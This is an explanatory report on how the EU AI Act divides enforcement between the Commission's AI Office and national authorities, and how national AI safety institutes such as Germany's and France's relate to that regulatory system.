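# How the EU AI Act and National AI Safety Institutes Work Together

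## The AI Act, its enforcers and the safety institutes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission enforces part of it through its AI Office, and authorities in the 27 member states enforce the rest. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without any power to regulate the companies that make it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, nine months before the AI Act entered into force, and several other governments have since created their own. Regulators and institutes are interested in many of the same AI models but differ in their legal powers and testing experience.

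### What the law covers

Most EU legislation is either a directive or a regulation. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national laws. A regulation is, in its standard closing words, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it needs no national version. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company that sells an AI product in Portugal and Poland faces the same rules in both. Member states must still designate the authorities that apply the rules, and they set many of the penalties.

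The EU has already amended the Act once. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, postponed several deadlines and widened the AI Office's powers. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, and the distinction largely decides which authority is in charge. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot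 or a program that ranks job applicants is a system, even if it is built on one of these models.

The Act also distinguishes between those who make AI and those who use it. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model, a Spanish software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and a French hospital uses the tool to sort job applications. The American company is the provider of the model, the Spanish firm is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. If the American company also sells its own chatbot in the EU, it is the provider of both a model and a system.

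### High-risk systems and systemic risk

The Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans some practices outright, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, and requires little of most others beyond some transparency. A system can fall into the legal category of high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive fields, among them employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these fields poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. It must then document that assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

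An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to carry out a conformity assessment (a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements). Medical devices are one example. The AI Omnibus narrowed this category somewhat. An AI function that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery.

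Systemic risk is a category for models. By law, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models on record. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A model can carry systemic risk whatever product it ends up in, so the category is separate from high-risk, which can cover a recruitment tool that runs on a modest model. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including risk assessment and model evaluation (testing a model's capabilities and dangers).

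Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training computation, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of scientists. According to the European Commission, the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop.

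Training computation is a convenient measure because a provider can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. As computation becomes a less reliable guide to capability, classification depends more on actual tests and on having someone able to carry them out.

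### The bodies that apply the Act

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity, so the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under the AI Omnibus, it also supervises certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own model.

National competent authorities handle most of the remaining oversight. Each member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating these authorities. Marcelin noted that the Commission's list of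 national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a mid-2026 overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also lists eight, and three of those entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still awaited a final national decision.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and the national authorities and helps them apply the Act consistently, but it has no enforcement powers.

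The Commission selects the independent experts who sit on the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a press release of 1 June, states that the panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as model classification and evaluation methods, and they can issue a formal warning that may lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. Industry, civil society and academia contribute their views through a separate advisory forum.

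### When the rules apply

The AI Act has entered into force, but its duties begin in stages. The dates below include the AI Omnibus's changes.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices, and a duty on companies to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
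| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) |
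| 2 August 2028 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of a product (Annex I) |

Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the duties of model providers took effect in August 2025, a year before the provisions on investigating and fining them. The Commission therefore could not enforce these duties until August 2026. By December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little enforcement practice to study.

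The second feature is the delay to the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, therefore, the Commission's supervision of advanced models is the area where regulators most need the kind of testing that safety institutes do.

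### Where the safety institutes came from

The institutes began outside EU law. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced models. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it also hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan established one in February 2024. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

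At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, a non-binding political declaration. The signatories welcomed the creation of publicly backed institutes and said they aimed to link them. The International Network followed in November.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a detailed early description of these bodies, counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. It treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three are government bodies without regulatory powers. They do technical work and have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI policy in general.

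The institutes shared a common design but differed in size. The UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute's funding was unclear.

Safety evaluations are at the centre of what these institutes do. An evaluation in this sense puts an AI system through a set of tasks to find out how it behaves and whether it could, for example, help someone to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues group the work around evaluations into three functions:

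- research, which covers the development of better tests and more basic work on AI safety;
- standards, which means guidelines and protocols that companies and governments can adopt;
- cooperation, in which the institutes connect governments, industry and researchers at home and abroad.

The study also records objections to the model. Some analysts feared the institutes would specialise too narrowly and neglect matters such as bias or competitiveness. Others thought they would duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, or that close working relations with AI companies could compromise their impartiality. The concern about impartiality is harder to dismiss for a body without regulatory powers, because such a body may depend on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

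Araujo and colleagues treat the EU's AI Office as a contemporary of the first wave of safety institutes but a different kind of institution. Like the institutes, it works on AI safety. It has a unit for the subject, its tasks include evaluating general-purpose models, it opened a technical dialogue with the US institute in July 2024, and it represents the EU at meetings of safety institutes. But unlike the first-wave institutes, it is a regulator. Araujo and colleagues write that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU, which overstates its role, since the Act leaves much to national authorities. The contrast with the first wave is still sound, because a company that ignores the AI Office risks a fine, whereas a first-wave institute has no rule it can enforce against a company that declines to work with it.

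### Duties without a named role for the institutes

The two kinds of body also differed in what they had done. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the UK institute with the AI Office in March 2025. By then the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, published a collection of benchmark tests and examined a model jointly with its US counterpart before release. The AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations and had not yet filled the post of lead scientific adviser. Its achievements included a process with more than 1,000 participants to draft the Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which model providers can show that they comply with the Act. The comparison was made before the Act's duties for model providers applied, so it is better evidence of where the two bodies started than of where they stand at the end of 2026.

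The AI Omnibus does not mention AI safety institutes, and the Act's list of definitions does not include them. Marcelin's account of the bodies that enforce the Act or assist with it also omits them.

The law allows for outside expertise. Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". The AI Omnibus allows the AI Office to appoint independent external experts and auditors when it supervises AI systems. A safety institute or its staff might fit these descriptions, but neither provision specifically mentions the institutes.

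The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the most advanced models, but much of the public sector's skill in testing them has built up in safety institutes, to which the Act assigns no role by name. The UK institute is among the best resourced of these, but the UK is outside the EU, and the Commission has no authority to require the institute's help.

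## Who may enforce the Act against which model or system

Exclusive competence is the sole legal power to supervise and enforce a set of rules in a given class of cases. Other authorities cannot open a case or impose a fine, even if they hold evidence of a breach and people on their territory are at risk. The AI Act uses exclusive competence to divide work between the Commission and the national authorities. A case about a general-purpose model always goes to the Commission. Who handles a case about a system depends on who developed the underlying model, where the system runs and what it is for.

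### The Commission's power over models

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for all general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they carry systemic risk. The Commission can, among other things, demand information, evaluate models under Article 92 and fine providers. National authorities have no equivalent powers. If the French authority suspected that Mistral, a French developer, had broken one of these rules, it could ask the Commission to act but could not pursue the breach itself.

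A model is usually available in the same form in all 27 member states, so national supervision could mean 27 inquiries into the same model. Systems are harder to assign to a supervisor. A police force's analysis tool, for example, may be used in a single country, under national law, by a public body that already has a supervisor.

### The Commission's power over systems

The original Article 75(1) allowed the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. It did not expressly exclude national authorities. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made this competence exclusive and extended it.

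The rule for a model and system from the same provider now also applies when they are developed by different companies within one "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several legal entities. A developer therefore cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary.

A separate rule puts AI systems under the AI Office if they are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or qualify as one themselves. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rule applies regardless of who developed the model, so it covers a platform that builds another company's model into its search function. The AI Office starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the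 platform, but it can also investigate breaches of the AI Act.

The same-provider rule has several exceptions, and in these cases national authorities remain in charge:

- AI systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic;
- systems that law enforcement or border management authorities provide;
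- systems that financial institutions provide, if Article 74(6) assigns them to a financial supervisor;
- systems for the administration of justice.

None of these exceptions applies to the platform rule.

Some exceptions depend on a system's purpose and others on its provider. A system for courts stays under national supervision whoever provides it, but a system for border control stays under national supervision only if a border authority provides it. Likewise, a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on its own model answers to its national financial supervisor, while a technology company that does the same answers to the AI Office.

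The clause covering police, border authorities and financial institutions is also ambiguous, because it ends with the condition that the systems fall under Article 74(6). The sensible reading is that this condition applies to financial institutions alone. Read literally, it could apply to all three, but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so the exception for police and border authorities would then cover nothing. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question.

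The AI Office's exclusive competence applies mainly to providers. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. National authorities supervise all other deployers, so one product can have two supervisors. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions and can fine them under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

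### Four cases

The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of system. In every row where the underlying model is general-purpose, the Commission supervises that model.

| System | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an outside deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot | AI Office | National authority |
| A hiring tool that another firm builds on the developer's model | National authority | National authority |
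| A medical device | National authority | National authority |
| A border-control system from a border authority | National authority | National authority |
| A border-control system that a company builds on its own model | AI Office | National authority |

If an American company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company for both under the same-provider rule. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Only the AI Office can enforce that duty against this company.

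A Dutch employer that gives the chatbot to its staff is a deployer, and the Dutch authority supervises it. If the employer turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the system's provider under Article 25 of the Act. The system and the model then have different providers, so the Dutch authority supervises the employer in its new role too.

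In the earlier example, a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool for a French hospital on the American company's model. The Spanish and American companies are unrelated, so the same-provider rule does not apply. National authorities supervise both the Spanish provider and the French hospital. The high-risk rules will not apply to the tool until December 2027.

If the American company buys the Spanish one, both belong to one undertaking and the AI Office takes over supervision of the provider. The AI Office also takes over if the Spanish company trains its own general-purpose model and rebuilds the tool on it, or if a very large platform integrates the tool. The applicants face the same kind of decision in each case.

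A national authority may also be unable to judge the tool without information about the American model. If it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, Article 75(3), which the AI Omnibus left in place, lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and builds diagnostic software on it that legally counts as a medical device. A national authority supervises the software, normally the one that already oversees medical devices, because the Annex I exception removes the software from the AI Office's supervision. The Commission still supervises the model. A general chatbot that its provider has not intended for medical use does not become a medical device just because doctors consult it, so its provider stays under the AI Office.

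How much of the AI Act applies to a high-risk system linked to an Annex I product depends on whether the product is in Section A or Section B, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Only a few articles apply directly to systems linked to Section B products, such as machinery. The Act's own high-risk requirements apply to systems linked to Section A products, such as medical devices.

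If a national border authority develops a border-control system on its own general-purpose model, the border exception applies and a national authority supervises the system. If the system is high-risk, Article 74(8) requires the supervising authority to be the data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions of independence.

If a private company builds the system on its own model and sells it to the border authority, the exception does not apply, because the border authority is not the provider. The AI Office supervises the company, and the national authority supervises the border authority. If the company uses another developer's model, the national authority supervises both the company and the border authority. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

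### How the two levels work together

When the AI Office supervises a system, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It may open an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline, or by formal decision, which the company must obey. In either case, the AI Office sends a copy to the authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is based.

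Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must give the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, it may fine the company under the Act's general scale. For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, in each case whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

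A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's jurisdiction can send the Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, the authority that handles communication with the EU. The request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either stating that it intends to act or explaining why it does not.

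The four-month limit applies only to that reply. Article 75 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, although the AI Office must report major developments to the country that asked. The article also gives the national authority no power to take over if the AI Office declines to act.

The AI Office must also notify a country's national authority before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system on that country's market. It must consult the authorities involved where appropriate, but neither the notice nor the consultation gives them a veto.

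Inspections depend more heavily on national help. AI Office officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but they must first inform the authority of the member state where the company or its representative is based. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must assist and, where appropriate, call in the police. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

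In countries that require a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would take the equivalent of 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The final law provides for adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. That unit's work differs from supervising systems, so the two figures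 are not directly comparable. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### What the member states wanted changed

The Commission's proposal would have centralised more oversight than the final law does. It exempted only products under Annex I from the same-provider rule, and it left the AI Office's enforcement powers to a later implementing act, which the Commission adopts itself. The Commission presented central oversight as a simplification and noted that member states would save the cost of supervising the systems concerned.

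National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council. By February 2026 the Council's second compromise text had added the critical infrastructure exception and written the AI Office's powers into the law itself. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the responses of 21 governments. Several accepted a strong central role for the AI Office. Germany supported AI Office supervision of very large platforms and of most systems from providers of models with systemic risk, and recognised that this could relieve national authorities. Spain had no objection to the central provision.

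The final law keeps the test for allocating the remaining systems, although Germany objected that supervision would depend arbitrarily on who had developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. For example, a change of ownership moves the hiring tool to another supervisor without changing its effect on applicants.

The Dutch and Polish governments also expected the AI Office's share of the work to grow, but for opposite reasons. The Netherlands thought that general-purpose models would become easier to build, so more organisations would develop both a model and the systems built on it. Poland worried that the market would concentrate in a few model providers, which would bring most AI supervision to the EU level. Either development would increase the number of systems that come from the same provider as their underlying model.

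The sharpest disagreement was over public authorities. Austria argued that supervisors of policing, migration, border control and the courts must be independent national bodies because they see sensitive data and internal procedures. It said the AI Office could not meet that condition because it was not independent of political functions. The Netherlands feared that AI Office inspectors could enter government premises, and Poland warned that access to public systems could expose the personal data of millions of people.

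The final text meets these concerns in part. It adds exceptions for systems that police and border authorities provide and for systems used in the administration of justice. It also requires national assistance when an investigation involves a public authority's data. But Austria and the Netherlands had wanted to protect national supervision of whole fields of use, including systems that companies supply. The AI Office still supervises those systems if companies build them on their own models, except in the administration of justice. Germany had asked for an exemption for credit scoring and insurance, and the final text exempts systems from financial institutions but not those from technology companies.

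Estonia and Ireland proposed limits on the AI Office's role that the law does not include. Estonia questioned whether exclusive EU supervision was compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve its aim well enough themselves. It proposed limiting the AI Office to cross-border cases. Ireland wanted the AI Office to step in on very large platforms only when the authority in the platform's home country had not acted. It argued that the EU should first find out whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act worked.

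The Netherlands also pointed to a possible gap, since no national authority could pursue a case that the AI Office chose not to pursue. Slovakia asked that national authorities be able to raise concerns on their own initiative. The procedure for reasoned requests now lets them do this and entitles them to an answer. This narrows the gap but does not close it, because if the AI Office refuses and explains why, the system still isn't investigated.

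The AI Office's discretion came out of the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that an earlier draft would have required the AI Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, while the February version only allowed it to. Austria objected that market surveillance authorities must take corrective action when they find a breach. The final law keeps the discretion to open an investigation.

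Sweden wanted national authorities to be able to refuse AI Office requests for assistance that would disrupt their own work. The final law does not give them this right, but it limits the national powers used for such assistance to what is necessary. Spain asked the AI Office to share the findings of outside audits with national authorities, which the Office must now do. Italy and Czechia wanted a clear definition of "undertaking". Article 75 still does not provide one, so companies with complex ownership may dispute which authority supervises them.

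The comments show what governments asked for, but not who secured each change. The European Parliament also took part in the final negotiations.

### How many national authorities exist

The division of powers depends on each member state having a functioning authority. The AI Office cannot replace a missing one, because it has competence over AI systems only in the cases set out in Article 75. In a country without a national authority, nobody can enforce the Act against the provider of an independently built hiring tool, or against most deployers.

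One week before the August 2025 deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found that 13 member states had still not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The study gave several reasons for the delays: in France, government bodies reportedly struggled to agree on who should have which powers; in Luxembourg, parliament was still examining a bill; and in Germany, early elections slowed the work.

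Marcelin found eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. That count understates later progress, because a country may choose an authority before its contact point appears on the list. On 17 June, the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), using a broader measure, counted nine member states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had pending legislation, had made announcements or had appointed only one of the two. The remaining six had designated neither.

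Some countries have acted since June. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July and gave a central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The June figures are therefore a minimum for the end of 2026.

Denmark shows that a national AI law does not guarantee full supervision. In April, the regulatory research firm Cullen International (2026) surveyed 19 countries and listed Denmark, Finland and Italy as the only ones with such a law in place. But on 6 August, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had not assigned national supervision and had no route for complaints. Both reports can be true if the Danish law covers only part of the Act.

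Governments can organise these authorities in two broad ways. In a centralised model, one body does most of the supervision, which gives companies a single point of contact and lets the state concentrate its scarce technical staff. In a distributed model, several existing regulators each supervise the systems in their field. Financial supervisors already know banks and medical device agencies know hospitals, but each regulator needs some AI expertise, and a system that crosses fields may have more than one supervisor.

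Most countries prefer to distribute market surveillance. The 2025 study of plans from 14 member states found that they generally centralised the approval of testing bodies but spread market surveillance across existing institutions. Cullen International found the same preference in April 2026 among countries that had proposed or designated authorities. Nine countries, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecommunications regulators.

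These choices can make the same law work differently across the EU. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. It concludes that differences in enforcement are now a bigger challenge to the single market than differences in national rules. Where a country lacks an authority, the gap for now mainly affects the enforcement of bans and transparency duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, it would also leave uses such as recruitment without a national supervisor.

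## How a safety institute differs from a regulator

A body's name is a poor guide to its powers. Some lists of AI safety institutes include Spain's AI supervision agency, which is a regulator. Germany's new institute is not a regulator, but its first staff and expertise come from two agencies that are. Three questions place such bodies more reliably:

- Does the body have legal powers over companies? Examples are the power to demand documents, enter premises, order a recall or impose a fine.
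- Does it decide on compliance? A decision that a product breaks the law has legal consequences, and the company can challenge it in court. A finding that a model can write working malware has no such consequences until an authority acts on it.
- Whom does it advise? Its audience may be a government, a regulator, companies or the public.

A body with a non-regulatory mandate has no legal powers over companies and does not decide whether they comply with the law. It can ask a developer for access, run tests and report the results, but the developer can refuse and the results are not binding. The body remains non-regulatory whoever receives its results, though who receives them does show how close it is to enforcement.

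Who receives a body's findings affects how close it is to enforcement. The AI Act's scientific panel cannot fine anyone or rule on a breach, so its mandate is non-regulatory, but it sends its warnings to the AI Office, which can act on them. An institute that runs identical tests and reports the same finding only to a prime minister's office is further from enforcement.

The AI Office is a regulator, but it also evaluates models, so testing alone does not make a body a safety institute in this sense.

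### Germany's institute on paper

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes members of the government and representatives of the security agencies, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The decision came more than two years after Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent.

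The German government formally launched its AI safety institute in Berlin on 31 August. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that the digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, with an initial core drawn from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. For now the institute is "virtual", meaning it uses the two agencies' existing capacities and has no permanent legal structure of its own.

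*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Law & AI and the fullest legal analysis, describes the German institute's mandate as purely non-regulatory. The German institute is to evaluate advanced models and cooperate with other scientific bodies, while the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities remain responsible for enforcement. BSI has also said that the institute will do no regulatory or market surveillance work.

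The German institute is meant mainly to advise the federal government on AI strategy, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The government also wants it to pass security-relevant findings to business and civil society. It is therefore an advisory body on all three questions.

It is less clear how firmly this mandate is fixed, because it rests on a council decision and government announcements. Under German constitutional law, the state needs a statute to impose duties on a company, so an announcement alone could not turn the institute into a regulator. The institute's subjects and audience are easier to change. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while in August the government promised a second phase with more subjects and capacity, and included the opportunities of AI as well as the risks.

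There is disagreement about which subjects a safety institute should cover. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the digital industry association wants a narrow research mandate, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence propose including privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in fields such as employment, healthcare and policing.

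A wide remit would not make the institute a regulator, since none of the three questions is about subject matter. But the institute would then be working in fields where other German bodies already decide on compliance. If it published a critical study of a hiring tool, it would be judging a kind of product that the market surveillance authorities are responsible for, and a company could face an official opinion from one body and a legal decision from another.

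Pralle and colleagues would widen the remit differently, arguing that an institute concerned with national security should look beyond general-purpose models with systemic risk, because a specialised model could be just as dangerous. Their example is a genome language model, trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, that could help someone design a pathogen. But they warn that defining advanced AI too broadly would overextend a small institute.

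### Staff and parent agencies

Germany's implementing law took effect a month before the institute's launch and made the Federal Network Agency an enforcer of the AI Act. According to its announcement of the law (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), the agency now supervises AI in radio equipment and certain systems in sensitive fields such as worker management, critical infrastructure and education. It also checks compliance with the Act's bans and transparency duties in its areas. It receives complaints from the public, and its coordination centre helps other German authorities with complex decisions.

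Other regulators keep authority over their own fields. The law, published in Germany's official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the financial supervisor BaFin responsible for AI systems directly connected with regulated financial activity if a company under BaFin's supervision sells or uses them. BSI has separate enforcement powers in information security. Both of the institute's parent agencies are therefore regulators under the same test that classifies the institute as an advisory body.

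The overlap was visible at a conference in Berlin on 23 September, in a panel on how to build the institute. The programme for AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) lists two panellists from German bodies, the vice-president of the Federal Network Agency and a department head from BSI. The third panellist was a deputy director of the UK institute.

A safety institute and a regulator can have separate legal powers even when they share staff and parent agencies. The same official may have the right to demand documents in one role but not in the other, and public administrations routinely work with such divisions. Knowledge is harder to separate, because an official who saw a model's safeguards fail in a voluntary test will still know about the failure when working on a later enforcement case.

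Suppose a developer lets the institute test an unreleased model, and a Federal Network Agency official finds a serious weakness. The agency cannot open a case against the developer, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But under Article 88, a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its enforcement powers where necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. Pralle and colleagues note that information a company shared voluntarily could contribute to a case against it in this way. BSI would not need the Commission if the weakness fell under its own information security powers.

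To use this route, the agency would have to show that it needed the Commission's help for its own supervision, for example of a product built on the model, and the Commission could still decide not to act. The institute was only three months old in December 2026, so there is little experience from which to judge the danger. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider what the agencies could do with the information as well as what they have done so far.

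Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and withhold confidential details about particular developers. This would work well for an institute with its own employees. It is hard to apply in the present phase because the institute relies on the two agencies' expertise to evaluate models, and any agency officials who run the tests would see the confidential details themselves. In a workable version, staff at each agency who test models for the institute would take no part in enforcement and would keep their files where enforcement staff cannot open them.

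Such a barrier makes the institute more credible as a scientific partner, but it also makes the lack of a formal route from evaluation to action a bigger problem, because the enforcers are the people who can act on a dangerous model. Wählisch asks which authority can demand corrective action after a serious finding, and when BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office must become involved. He argues that without a formal route, the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing.

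The rules could address both concerns by letting an institute keep ordinary test results confidential while requiring it to report any imminent danger to a named authority. Developers would know about this exception before they agreed to a test. Germany would have to put this rule in writing, and the rule would need to cover the agencies' staff for as long as the institute remains virtual.

### A company as the long-term form

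A separate legal entity would settle more of the question. Pralle and colleagues argue for a limited company wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation projects. SPRIND is a company of this kind and has had its own law since 2023. An institute in this form could employ its own researchers instead of borrowing officials from the two agencies.

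The proposal is partly about pay, because public-sector collective agreements would not bind the company as they bind a federal authority. A separate rule generally stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND's law lets the company make exceptions for compelling reasons. The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its annual federal funding more freely and carry that money into later years, which could suit an institute whose research priorities may shift within months.

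The company form would not bring these freedoms automatically. Parliament would have to provide for them, and a body under public law might be able to obtain similar ones. A company would also not be independent of the government, which, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. The new form would separate the institute much more from the two enforcement agencies than from the ministries above them.

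The German government has not chosen a form for its AI safety institute. In late October, it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Outside proposals for its funding range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

### France's institute without a legal entity

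France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. It links four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead INESIA together.

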